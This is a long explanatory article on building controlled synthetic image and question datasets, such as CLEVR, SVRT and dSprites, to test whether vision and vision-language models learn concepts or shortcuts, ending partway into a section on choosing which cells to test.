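# Testing what a model has learned with controlled synthetic datasets

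## What a single accuracy score leaves out

A controlled synthetic dataset is a collection of test items that a computer program generates. Whoever runs the program specifies what each item contains, such as a small red triangle in the top left corner of an image, and the program stores the correct answer with the image. Researchers use these datasets to find out whether a model has learned a particular concept, such as "triangle" or "left of", or has learned some other way to get the usual questions right. Most of the work concerns models that handle images, including vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

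To train a machine learning model, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match the answers attached to a large collection of examples, called the training set. Developers then try the model on a test set of examples that were not used in training. They commonly get both sets by splitting one pool of data at random. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this keeps the test examples similar in kind to the training examples. A benchmark is a test set that many developers share to compare their models. In its introduction to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says that developers may do anything with the training set, and that results on the test set decide the ranking. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. The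 single average accuracy that developers report for a model on a benchmark is its headline score.

People usually use a benchmark to measure something broader than performance on its test items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A benchmark needs evidence that its metric reflects the phenomenon, but only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any.

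### One score, different models

Suppose a benchmark asks a model to name the shape in each of 1,000 images. In 900 of them the shape is upright and centred, and in the other 100 it is tilted or in a corner. One model gets 92% right in both groups. A second model gets all 900 ordinary images right but only 20 of the 100 unusual ones. Both models have 920 correct answers and so score 92%, even though the second gets most of the tilted or off-centre shapes wrong.

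The range of models that fit one score follows from how the average works. If the unusual images make up a share w of the test set, and the model's accuracy is a on the ordinary images and b on the unusual ones, then

headline score = (1 − w) × a + w × b.

If a model scores 0.92 and unusual images make up a tenth of the test set (w = 0.1), its accuracy on those images, b, can be anywhere between 0.2 and 1. If a condition makes up 8% of the test set or less, the model can fail on every such image and still score 92%. Improvement is just as hard to see in the overall score. At w = 0.1, doubling the second model's accuracy on the unusual images from 20% to 40% would raise its score by only two points.

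A single accuracy score can hide weaknesses in real models. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) re-examined a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The model found 98.1% of the fractures in the test set, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which accounted for 38 of the 643 cases. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested language models by rewording each benchmark question several times without changing its meaning. Four models within 2.8 points of one another in accuracy on GSM8K differed by up to 11.1 points in the share of questions they answered correctly under every wording.

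To tell such models apart, a researcher has to score them separately on each condition. The terms for this come from the statistics of experiments. A factor is a property the experimenter can set independently, such as shape, size, location or orientation. A level is one value of a factor, such as "small" for size. A cell is one combination of levels across the factors, such as a small T, rotated by 45 degrees, at top left. JMP's *Key Concepts for Design of Experiments* describes cleaning titanium parts with two bath times and three solutions, which gives six cells (JMP calls them "treatments"). The number of cells grows quickly. Five shapes in three sizes, nine locations and eight orientations make 1,080.

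### Why natural test sets hide the difference

A test set of photographs or old exam questions fills those cells unevenly and leaves many empty. Most pictures of mugs, for example, show the mug upright. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on such data in part. They give the example of a benchmark made from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the score doesn't measure performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

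Properties also occur together. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe models that classify cows well until the cow appears on a beach. Such a model has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the usual test items without using the intended concept. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot expose this shortcut, because its cows usually stand on grass too.

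In a toy example of this mechanism, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task. A model can use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three give perfect accuracy on new images with the same layout, and the network did very well on those. When location no longer predicted the shape, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to use location. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in the image, could not have learned this shortcut.

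Both problems appear in the chest X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied. A model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of sick from healthy. It scored 0.94 on cases with a visible chest drain and 0.77 on cases without one. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on untreated patients, for whom the condition is life-threatening. The overall score barely showed this gap because 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain.

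Collecting more data does not reliably help, because even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues note. Newer models still take them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading regularities in questions about real-world images and tested 15 large vision-language models. Even the best model frequently relied on such regularities. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed 75% of the visual tokens, the pieces into which a vision-language model divides an image, and accuracy on the benchmark tested hardly changed. This result is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the model, because it shows that the questions can be answered from a fraction of the picture but not how the model would handle questions that need the rest.

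*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the worry with Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to answer arithmetic questions. Careful observation showed that the horse was reacting to cues from the people around it. Similarly, a model may correctly answer "What covers the ground?" with "snow" because people who write questions about photographs tend to ask about the ground when there is snow on it.

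### From SVRT to dSprites

Artificial data is almost as old as neural networks, but its use as a systematic test of visual and verbal concepts took shape in the 2010s. In *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems. Each problem has two categories of black-and-white images that differ by a rule, such as whether the small shape is inside or outside the large one, or whether the two shapes are identical. The program draws new random shapes every time, so memorising them doesn't help. The researchers left out natural objects, texture, shadow and noise to test only reasoning about arrangement. Users of SVRT can vary the rule and the number of training examples. People typically needed fewer than 20 examples to find a rule. With that many, the standard learning programs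 of the time did no better than chance, and even after 10,000 examples per category, the better of them got below a 10% error rate on only 11 of the 23 problems.

SVRT also showed that generated data can still contain shortcuts. Fleuret and colleagues had equalized the average number of black pixels between categories, but other statistical differences remained. In one problem, the small shape is inside the large one in the first category and outside it in the second, so the black pixels are more spread out in the second. A crude test of that spread, which did not check whether one shape was inside the other, separated the categories with an error rate of only 9%.

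*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) applied the approach to text with 20 tasks known as bAbI. A simulation similar to a text adventure game moves characters and objects between rooms, describes the events in short sentences and generates questions whose answers are in its records. The design was modelled on software testing, where each test checks one behaviour as simply as possible. One task requires a single fact (where is Mary?), another requires two (John has the football and John is in the playground, so where is the football?), and others cover counting, negation or relative size. Users choose the skill and can generate as much training data as they like.

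SHAPES, from *Neural Module Networks* (2015), has 244 yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether there is a red shape above a circle. It contains 15,616 pairs of image and question. *Learning to Reason* (2017) describes the images as showing shapes of different colours and sizes on a three-by-three grid. Each question combines two to four attributes, object types or relations, and the dataset mainly varies how many of these elements a question combines.

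CLEVR, which Johnson and colleagues named in homage to the horse Clever Hans, contains 100,000 images and almost a million questions, all generated by program. Each image shows three to ten solid objects. An object has one of three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds, and it can stand at any free position. The questions ask a model to identify, count or compare the objects. Every image comes with a full record of its contents, so users can sort a model's answers by the type of question or by the attributes involved.

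CLEVR draws its scenes at random. *dSprites*, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), instead contains every combination of five properties exactly once: three shapes (a square, an ellipse and a heart), six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, for a total of 737,280 images. Statisticians call this a crossed design. None of these properties gives any information about another, so the link between stars and corners in the toy case above could not arise. Matthey and colleagues made the set for a narrower purpose, to check whether models that learn without labels represent the properties separately.

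Researchers still build suites like these. *KamonBench* (2026) generates each image from known symbolic choices and scores a model's description one factor at a time. *CompoSET* (2026) uses images of the same scene that differ in one named factor and tests whether a model can match each caption to its image. All 22 models tested performed at or below chance. They were dual encoders, which process image and caption separately and measure how well the two match, so the result does not directly apply to vision-language models that answer in text.

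### Testing a model and controlling its training

Much of the work with synthetic suites tests models that have already been trained. A researcher might show the generated images to a company's vision-language model and record where it goes wrong. This requires no access to the training data, and the findings apply to the model people actually use, but they are harder to explain. If the model fails on tilted Ts, it may have seen very few of them in training, or it may have seen thousands and learned nothing general from them, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

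Researchers can settle that question by generating the training data as well. Johnson and colleagues made a version of CLEVR in which all cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, all cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, and spheres come in every colour. They trained models on it and then tested them on a version with the cube and cylinder palettes swapped. Researchers know that a model in this experiment has seen cubes and red objects in training, but never a red cube. If it gets red cubes wrong, the reason is not a lack of experience with red or with cubes. However, the results come from a model trained for the experiment, often a small one, and provide little evidence about what a commercial model has learned from its far larger training set.

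In both uses, the main attraction is that the answers are exact. When a program places four cubes in a scene, the correct count is known. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) reports that people often disagreed about the answers in VQA-v1, a large benchmark of photographs with questions from crowd workers, and that many of the questions asked for opinions. A program can also generate unlimited new items, which matters because models may have seen published items during training. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks in their review reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. If the dataset is designed carefully, its factors are also independent, so a researcher can change an object's size without changing anything else.

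Testing on synthetic datasets means giving up natural images. Fleuret and colleagues call their own images a gross oversimplification of the natural world, and Kabir and colleagues point out that models can overfit to CLEVR's few objects. Even a system that has learned nothing can score well on a synthetic dataset. Johnson and colleagues remark that a program hand-written around CLEVR's rules might do well on it and be useless anywhere else. They recommend using CLEVR together with other datasets. *Neural Module Networks* gives the same advice for SHAPES, on the grounds that success on it is necessary but by no means sufficient for answering questions about images reliably.

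## Deciding what would count as having the concept

Before generating any images, a researcher has to decide which answers would show that a model has the concept. The claim that a model knows what "left of" means is too vague to test until the researcher writes down how a model with the concept would answer as particular factors change, and how a model using a shortcut would answer.

A model that has a concept should keep its answer when an irrelevant factor changes (invariance) and change its answer when a relevant factor does (sensitivity). It needs both, because a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly invariant, and a model that guesses will often change its answer when it should.

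### Which changes should matter for "left of"

Even a simple relation needs a definition. Johnson and colleagues found it hard to generate questions about CLEVR's three-dimensional scenes that matched everyday use of "behind" or "left", which depends on context as well as position. They settled for a rule based on the camera, in which one object is behind another if it lies further along the direction the camera points, measured on the ground. The other relations work the same way. The rule is simpler for flat shapes, where the circle is left of the square if its centre has the smaller horizontal coordinate.

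An image 100 pixels wide has a circle at 20 and a square at 60, and the question is "Is the circle left of the square?" A model could reach the right answer, "yes", by comparing the two positions, or by a shortcut that answers "yes" whenever the shape named first is in the left half of the image. The table compares the two rules as the item changes.

| Change to the item | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
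|---|---|---|
| Recolour or resize either shape | stays yes | stays yes |
| Move the circle up or down | stays yes | stays yes |
| Swap the two shapes | changes to no | changes to no |
| Ask whether the square is left of the circle | changes to no | changes to no |
| Move both shapes 35 pixels to the right | stays yes | changes to no |
| Move the square to the far left, past the circle | changes to no | stays yes |

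Colour, size and height are irrelevant. The shapes' relative horizontal positions are relevant, and so is the order in which the question names the shapes. A suite made from the first four rows would look thorough, but a model using the shortcut would get full marks on it.

Current models still fail some of these checks. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, tested several open vision-language models on questions about photographs. In most of the remaining errors, the models gave the same relation whichever object the question asked about, so they were not sensitive to the order of the names.

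The same experiments show why a changed answer can be weak evidence of sensitivity. A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and attaches a position code to each one. Cui and colleagues mirrored these codes from left to right without changing the pixels. In three models, this produced the same answer as flipping the image itself on 84.3% to 93.2% of the left–right questions. But those questions had only two possible answers, so anything that confused a model could also flip its answer. Shifting the codes by half the image flipped most answers too. A test with four options (left, right, on, under) at least shows whether the answer changes to the opposite side or to another option.

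### CLEVR and the left half of the image

If a program places two shapes at independent random positions, the left-half shortcut gives the right answer 75% of the time. It fails only when both shapes are in the same half of the image and the shape named first is nearer the middle. Each condition has a probability of one half, so the shortcut fails on a quarter of the items.

Johnson and colleagues looked for this shortcut in models they had trained on CLEVR. They could do so because CLEVR stores each question as a small program that runs on the record of the scene. For one question, about the material of the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere, the program finds the sphere, collects the objects in front of it, picks out the purple cube and looks up its material. The image for this question has only one purple cube in the front half, so a model can find the cube without looking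 for the sphere.

To find all such questions, the researchers changed the step that collects the objects in front of the sphere so that it ignored the sphere and collected everything in the front half of the image. They made the same change for "behind", "left" and "right", then ran the programs again. They removed every question whose answer stayed the same, because it could not separate the relation from the shortcut.

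On the remaining questions about an object's attributes, the best model did significantly worse than on the full set. No model beat a network that never saw the image on counting questions, and none beat always giving the most common answer on questions about whether an object exists. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial relations mean and relied on absolute position in the image.

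The fall in accuracy fits that explanation, but removing questions can also make a test harder in other ways. In a separate analysis, Johnson and colleagues cut each program down to the shortest version that still gave the right answer. "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" reduces to "What color is the cube?" if every cube in the scene is brown. All the models made more errors on questions whose shortest programs were longer. Questions that remain after the left-half filter may need longer programs on average, which would lower the accuracy even of a model that didn't use the shortcut. Comparing questions whose shortest programs are the same length would deal with this, as would checking whether a model's wrong answers are the ones the shortcut gives.

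Some suites cannot show whether a model has learned how two objects relate or only where each one is in the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places one shape at the centre of a three-by-three grid and another to the left, right, above or below, then asks for the relation. The central shape never moves, so the other shape is left of it exactly when it is in the left half of the image. A model could therefore get a perfect score without comparing the two shapes. The layout still suits the paper's purpose, which is to compare pairs of images that differ in a single feature. *Lost in Space?* (2026) instead uses separate tasks for where one object is in the image and how two objects relate. It reports that newer models do significantly better on such questions than those of 2023.

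### Same or different

The concept "same" is harder to define by its factors, because it depends on whether two objects match rather than on any particular colour, shape or position. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that this made it a good test of the limits of convolutional networks.

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) first trained nine small convolutional networks on each of the 23 SVRT problems. The networks did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about spatial arrangement. But the images also differed between problems, for example in the number of shapes, so the relation might not have been the cause. The researchers therefore wrote a new generator that scatters small square patterns over a blank background, and gave each image two labels. One records whether any two patterns are identical, and the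 other records whether the patterns are arranged horizontally or vertically. Because both tasks used the same images, any difference in difficulty had to come from the rule.

They then varied the size of the patterns and the size of the image, training a network from scratch ten times in each condition on 20 million images. Three accounts of what the network learns predict different results:

- If it learns the general relation, neither change should make much difference.
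- If it memorises patterns, larger patterns should make learning much harder. A three-by-three pattern has 512 possible versions, and a seven-by-seven one has about 563 trillion.
- If it learns a separate comparison for each pair of positions, larger images should make learning harder and larger patterns should not.

On the horizontal–vertical task, every run succeeded almost at once. On the same–different task, larger patterns had no visible effect, but more than half of the runs never rose above chance once the image was wider than 60 pixels. This fits the account based on pairs of positions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learn "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the image from another so that identical patterns cancel out. They inferred these templates from the results rather than observing them. Adding more patterns also lowered accuracy somewhat,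 which the template account does not predict.

Two further experiments supported the view that the networks had not learned a general relation. A network that received each pattern as a separate image learned the task at every image size, so separating the objects accounted for much of the difficulty. The researchers also tested a relation network, which is designed to compare objects, on coloured squares and circles. As in CLEVR's colour swap, they left one combination, such as cyan squares, out of training but kept cyan circles and green squares. Accuracy rose to about 90% on the training images and stayed at chance on images with the missing combination.

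In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the SVRT experiments with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and it succeeded. The earlier failure therefore came at least partly from using small networks. They note that other researchers had cited the earlier work as evidence that networks without feedback connections cannot learn same–different relations at all.

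But success on SVRT doesn't prove that a network compares objects. An image's Fourier spectrum describes it as a sum of waves, and two identical shapes make a repeating pattern that produces peaks in this spectrum. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that used the spectrum to solve many of the same–different problems from only 20 training images.

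### New kinds of shapes

The ResNet-50 experiments used new test images, but the same program drew the shapes for both training and testing. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) argued that such images cannot show whether a model has learned the general relation or a rule tied to the images' appearance. They kept the task and wrote nine new generators, which drew regular polygons, irregular polygons, open outlines, thicker lines, coloured lines, filled shapes, scrambled shapes, arrows, and bent lines made from two open squares.

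A ResNet-50 trained on 28,000 of the original images scored above 0.9 on new images of the original kind, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored at least 0.8 on polygons and open outlines, which look most like the original images, but 0.7 or lower on coloured lines, filled shapes, bent lines and arrows. A model that had learned "same" should not do badly just because the shapes are filled in.

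One objection is that the network may simply have been unable to process unfamiliar images. Puebla and Bowers addressed this by adding a second task, judging whether the lower shape was to the right or left of the upper one. They trained networks on both tasks with all ten kinds of shape, then tested them on four more kinds. Every network was close to perfect on the left–right task, so it could at least locate the new shapes. On the same–different task, scores were between 0.7 and 0.8 for rectangles and lower for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The connected squares differed from the bent lines used in training only by one added horizontal stroke.

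On the new shapes, the networks' errors were mostly cases where they classified two different shapes as the same. This suggests they had learned something closer to "similar enough", with a threshold that suited the training shapes. Puebla and Bowers concluded that same–different relations are beyond current convolutional networks.

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, which can compare any patch of an image with any other from its first layer. The network had already learned from 400 million captioned images through a procedure called CLIP. The researchers trained it further on one of four kinds of object (random squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects) and then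 tested it on all four.

After training on squiggles, the model got 97.7% right on characters, 99.1% on coloured shapes and 96.7% on photographs. After training on photographs, it got 100% on new photographs and 50.0%, which is chance, on squiggles. An ordinary test on new photographs would have made the photograph-trained model look slightly better than the squiggle-trained one. These figures are medians of five training runs, and one of the squiggle runs generalised much less well.

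Tartaglini and colleagues also considered whether a model could follow a simpler rule, comparing small patches instead of whole objects. This was possible because two objects in all these images counted as the same only if every pixel matched. To test this, they rendered three-dimensional objects turned at different angles on a table, so that two copies of an object never matched pixel for pixel. The CLIP transformers still got 80% to 90% right without training on such images, which is strong evidence against a rule that needs identical pixels.

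Coloured shapes allow another shortcut. In the training images, the two objects in a "different" pair differed in colour, texture and shape, so a model could tell them apart by comparing any one of the three. The researchers made new pairs that matched in some properties but not others, and recorded how often each model answered "same". The table shows what three rules predict, followed by the results for three vision transformers.

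| "Same" answers (%) when the pair matches in | Shape only | Colour only | Colour and shape | Colour and texture | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: everything must match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Rule: colour must match | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule: shape must match | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No earlier training, trained on coloured shapes | 15 | 86 | 87 | 96 | 97 |
| CLIP, trained on coloured shapes | 1 | 12 | 41 | 89 | 100 |
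| CLIP, trained on plain grey shapes | 4 | 0 | 47 | 2 | 100 |

The model with no earlier training scored 91% on ordinary test items, but the table shows that it was mostly comparing colours. Both CLIP models scored 100% on ordinary items. On pairs that matched in colour and texture but not shape, however, one classified 89% as "same" and the other 2%. Neither CLIP model follows any of the three rules exactly.

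*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) later extended the positive results by showing that convolutional networks can also learn the relation through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones.

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) uses items on which matching by object and matching by pattern always give different answers. A model sees two rows of shapes with the same made-up name, both following a pattern such as small–large–small. It then chooses which of two new rows should also get the name. One repeats the pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the old objects but breaks the pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the row that repeats the pattern every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 43% of trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 32%. When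 the prompt told them to think step by step, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose to 100% and GPT-5.4-mini to 83%.

Even with this design, a model could choose correctly by following a third rule, picking the row that has only one shape. The row that repeats the pattern uses a single shape throughout, like the named examples, while the other row mixes shapes.

### A procedure for separating rival rules

These experiments suggest a way to plan a suite, similar to how writers of grid puzzles build many puzzles around one concept.

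1. Write the concept as a rule that a program can apply to the record of a scene, and write each rival in the same form. Likely rivals use absolute position, a single attribute such as colour, or only part of the question.
2. Run all the rules on a large batch of generated items and count how often each rival disagrees with the concept. With two shapes at random positions, the left-half rule disagrees on a quarter of the items.
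3. Generate more of the items on which they disagree, but keep some on which they agree. If the suite contained only items on which the left-half rule fails, the opposite rule ("yes" if the shape is in the right half) would get everything right. With equal numbers of both kinds, each of these rules scores 50%.
4. Before testing, write down what each rule predicts for each kind of item, then compare the model's answers with those predictions as well as with the correct answers.

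Reducing the list to a single rule isn't always necessary. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) formalizes this for a task in which the model has to eliminate rules itself. The model sees one example of an unknown concept and a few images that are not examples. Suppose the example has a cat-like shape, a certain texture and a certain pattern. The concept could require any one, two or all three of these, which makes 2³ − 1 = 7 possible rules. If one of the other images has the same texture and pattern but a different shape, it eliminates three rules: texture alone, pattern alone, and the two together.

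All four remaining rules exclude an image without the cat-like shape and include an image with all three properties. They give different answers for a cat-like shape with a new texture and pattern, so the evidence does not settle that case. Ogata and colleagues settle it by assuming that a single property defines the concept. When the prompt included this assumption and named the three kinds of property, Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.4% and GPT-6.1 Terra 88.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

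A researcher can treat a model's answers in the same way. If two rules both fit the answers and agree on every item the claim is meant to cover, the researcher doesn't need to choose between them. If the rules disagree on items that matter but the suite contains none, the researcher needs to change the generator so that it produces some. In the three-by-three grid, moving the reference shape away from the centre would be enough.

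Sometimes no possible item separates two rules. "The circle is left of the square" and "the square is right of the circle" always have the same answer, so only evidence from inside the model could show which one it computes. In other cases separating items exist, but the researcher cannot make them, or they would look so unusual that a failure could have many causes. The claim then has to be narrow enough to be true whichever rule the model uses. A perfect score on the three-by-three grid would support "the model can tell which side of a central shape another shape is on", but not "the model understands 'left of'".

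## Building the generator

A generator first describes a scene as data. It then computes the correct answer and draws the image from that description, and it saves every setting it used.

Zhou (2026) built a small generator of this kind for *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*. The program chooses how many objects to include and makes a list that gives each one a shape, a colour, a size and its own square on a four-by-four grid. It then draws the objects as a 128-by-128-pixel image and fills in a template to make a question such as "How many navy triangles are there?" It gets the answer by counting the navy triangles in the list. The 15 shapes and 12 colours are in a separate file, so a researcher can change them without editing the rest of the program.

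### How CLEVR makes scenes and questions

CLEVR follows the same order with richer scenes and much longer questions. For each object, Johnson and colleagues' program randomly picks a position and one of the 96 combinations of shape, size, material and colour. It stores the result as a scene graph, in which each node is an object with its attributes, and each link is a relation such as "left of".

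Blender, a free 3D graphics program, turns the scene graph into an image. No two objects may intersect, and each must be at least partly visible. The generator also keeps a small horizontal and vertical margin between the centres of any two objects in the image, since otherwise it could be unclear which is further left. It shifts the camera and lights slightly from image to image.

The small program behind each question is a chain of simple functions. For "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?", the chain is:

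1. Take all the objects and keep the spheres.
2. Check that exactly one is left.
3. Collect everything to the right of it and keep the cubes.
4. Check again that exactly one is left.
5. Look up its colour.

If either check fails, the question is ill-posed. For example, "the cube to the right of the sphere" is ambiguous if two cubes are there. A question is degenerate if part of it is unnecessary. If the scene has only one cube, a model can find it without knowing what "right" means. The generator discards ill-posed and degenerate questions. It keeps questions about scenes in which all the cubes have the same colour, because picking out one cube still requires the full wording.

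Johnson and colleagues organised the questions into 90 families. Each family has one template for the chain of functions and an average of four for the wording. The researchers wrote one or two wordings for each family, and crowd workers rephrased them. A template for "How many things are there?" has slots for a colour and a material. Filling in red and leaving the material empty gives "How many red things are there?"

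Some templates have as many as 19 slots, and most ways of filling them give a bad question. Trying combinations at random would take far too long, so the generator fills one slot at a time and drops a partly filled template once the scene rules it out. If the scene has no spheres, the generator skips all questions about what is to the right of a sphere.

The last step is to balance the answers. If most questions with a certain wording had the answer "yes", a model could learn to answer "yes" to that wording. The generator therefore discards some questions so that the answers within each family are about equally common. This worked well for questions about attributes. A network given only the question named the right colour about 12.5% of the time, the same as guessing among eight colours.

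Balancing the answers worked less well for counting questions, because no counting question about an image with three objects can have the answer nine. The network that was given only the question got 42% of the counting questions right. It also got 60% of the yes-or-no questions about existence right, where guessing gives 50%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that it used the length of the question to predict the answer, since a "large red cube" is less likely to exist than a "red cube", and one question family can contain both phrases.

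### A suite of 864 cells

A much smaller suite is easier to follow through the later stages of testing. Each of its images shows a single shape on a white background of 768 by 768 pixels, and the model has to name the shape.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Shape | T, L, arrow, heart |
| Size | 48, 96 or 192 pixels across |
| Location | the nine squares of a three-by-three grid |
| Orientation | upright, or turned clockwise by 45, 90, 135, 180, 225, 270 or 315 degrees |

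The design is fully crossed, so it has 4 × 3 × 9 × 8 = 864 cells. Each cell has ten images, for a total of 8,640. Guessing gives an accuracy of 25%.

The ten images in a cell must differ, or the model would see the same picture ten times. Each has a different one of ten colours, so every colour appears exactly once in every cell and cannot give away the shape. The program also shifts the shape by a random amount, up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. The record for one image might look like this:

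```
id: 00417            seed: 417
shape: T             size: 48
location: top left   centre: (118, 141)
orientation: 45      colour: navy
canvas: 768 x 768    background: white
options: heart, T, arrow, L
answer: T
```

The record includes the order of the options because a model may favour whichever comes first. *CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025), a similar crossed suite, shuffles the options so that every order appears equally often. Four options have 24 possible orders, so here each order appears with 90 images of each shape.

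The seed is the number that starts the program's random choices, and running the program again with the same seed produces the same image. *ShapeCodeBench* (Kumar, 2026) saves the seed, the list of shapes and the drawing settings with every image. It also publishes a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one pixel does, so other researchers can check that their images are identical. New seeds give a fresh test set, but Kumar notes that a model can still learn what the generator's images are like in general.

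### Traps in each factor

Some of the numbers in the table look arbitrary, but other choices would have tied the factors together or left some levels without meaning.

**Orientation.** A circle looks the same at every rotation, and a square looks the same after every quarter turn. Rotating a square in 45-degree steps therefore gives only two different images, one of which is a diamond. The suite in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* can treat squares and diamonds as separate shapes because it doesn't rotate them. If it did, some images would have two correct answers. An equilateral triangle looks the same after 120 degrees, so one labelled 135 degrees is only 15 degrees from upright. Symmetric shapes make a model look less sensitive to rotation than it is. The T, L, arrow and heart each have eight different orientations in 45-degree steps.

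In 3D, surface patterns can break an object's symmetry. Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) point out that the spheres and cylinders in *CLEVRTEX*, a version of CLEVR with textured materials, are symmetric but the materials on them are not. They also added a monkey's head, which has no such symmetry.

**Size and location.** A large shape centred near the edge of the image would be cut off. If a generator places each shape wherever it fits, only small shapes end up near the edges, and a model's poor results there may be due to size rather than location. In the 864-cell suite, a grid square is 256 pixels wide and the largest shape is 192, which leaves 32 pixels on each side. The program lets shapes of all three sizes move only that far, although the smaller ones have more room.

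The size in the table is the diameter of the smallest circle that encloses the shape, because this doesn't change when the shape rotates. The width of the bounding box does change, and for a square it grows by 41% when the square rotates by 45 degrees. But shapes with the same diameter have different areas, and a heart covers more pixels than an L. Giving them equal areas would make the L longer than the heart, so a designer has to choose whether to keep diameter or area equal.

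Rejecting invalid samples can also introduce correlations between factors. When a new object collides with an existing one, the CLEVRTEX generator picks the new object's position, size and rotation again. Large objects collide more often, so crowded scenes should end up with a higher proportion of small objects than the generator was set to produce.

Kumar controls how often shapes are cut off. No shape is cut off at the easy level, while the probability is set to 1 at the hard level. However, the hard level also has more shapes, a smaller minimum size and overlaps, so lower accuracy there does not show that cut-off shapes are the problem. To test that, a researcher would need to vary the cut-off probability separately from the other settings.

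Many systems shrink an image before the model receives it, so shapes can reach the model smaller than the generator drew them. The networks that Johnson and colleagues tested on CLEVR took images of 224 by 224 pixels. At that resolution, the 48-pixel shapes in the 864-cell suite would be 14 pixels across.

Companies that offer vision-language models have their own rules for resizing images. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, report that recent Claude models shrink a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 2,212 by 1,659. OpenAI's default setting keeps large images at full size but rejects very large ones. To measure what gets lost, Vohra and Xu printed five-character codes on grey backgrounds of different sizes. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 to read half the codes, the capitals had to be 4.2 pixels tall on a background 1,024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels tall on one 8,000 pixels wide. A shape that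 is easy to see in one suite may therefore be invisible in another that draws it at the same pixel size on a larger canvas.

Under these rules, a 768 by 768 pixel image reaches both Claude and OpenAI's models at full size. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) recommends measuring an object by the number of visual tokens it spans, which a researcher can calculate before running the model. Each of Claude's visual tokens covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the smallest shapes here span about 1.7 tokens.

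If objects sit on a grid, a model can describe their positions in words, such as "circle top left, square centre", and answer questions about the arrangement from that description without looking at the image again. To prevent this, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) placed objects at arbitrary coordinates in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, too many for a short description.

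This matters less when the task is to name a single shape. The 864-cell suite uses the grid to sort the results and adds the random shift to vary the exact positions. The shift also varies how a shape falls across the 32-pixel-wide patches that OpenAI's models divide an image into. Without it, a shape would fall across the patches in exactly the same way at all nine locations, because 256 is a multiple of 32.

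### Which cells to test

Crossing every factor is the most thorough design, but it isn't always practical. The smallest alternative is to pick a starting point and change one factor at a time. If a researcher starts from a large upright T in the centre, there are three other shapes, two other sizes, eight other locations and seven other orientations to try. Including the starting point, that makes 21 cells, or 210 images at 10 per cell.

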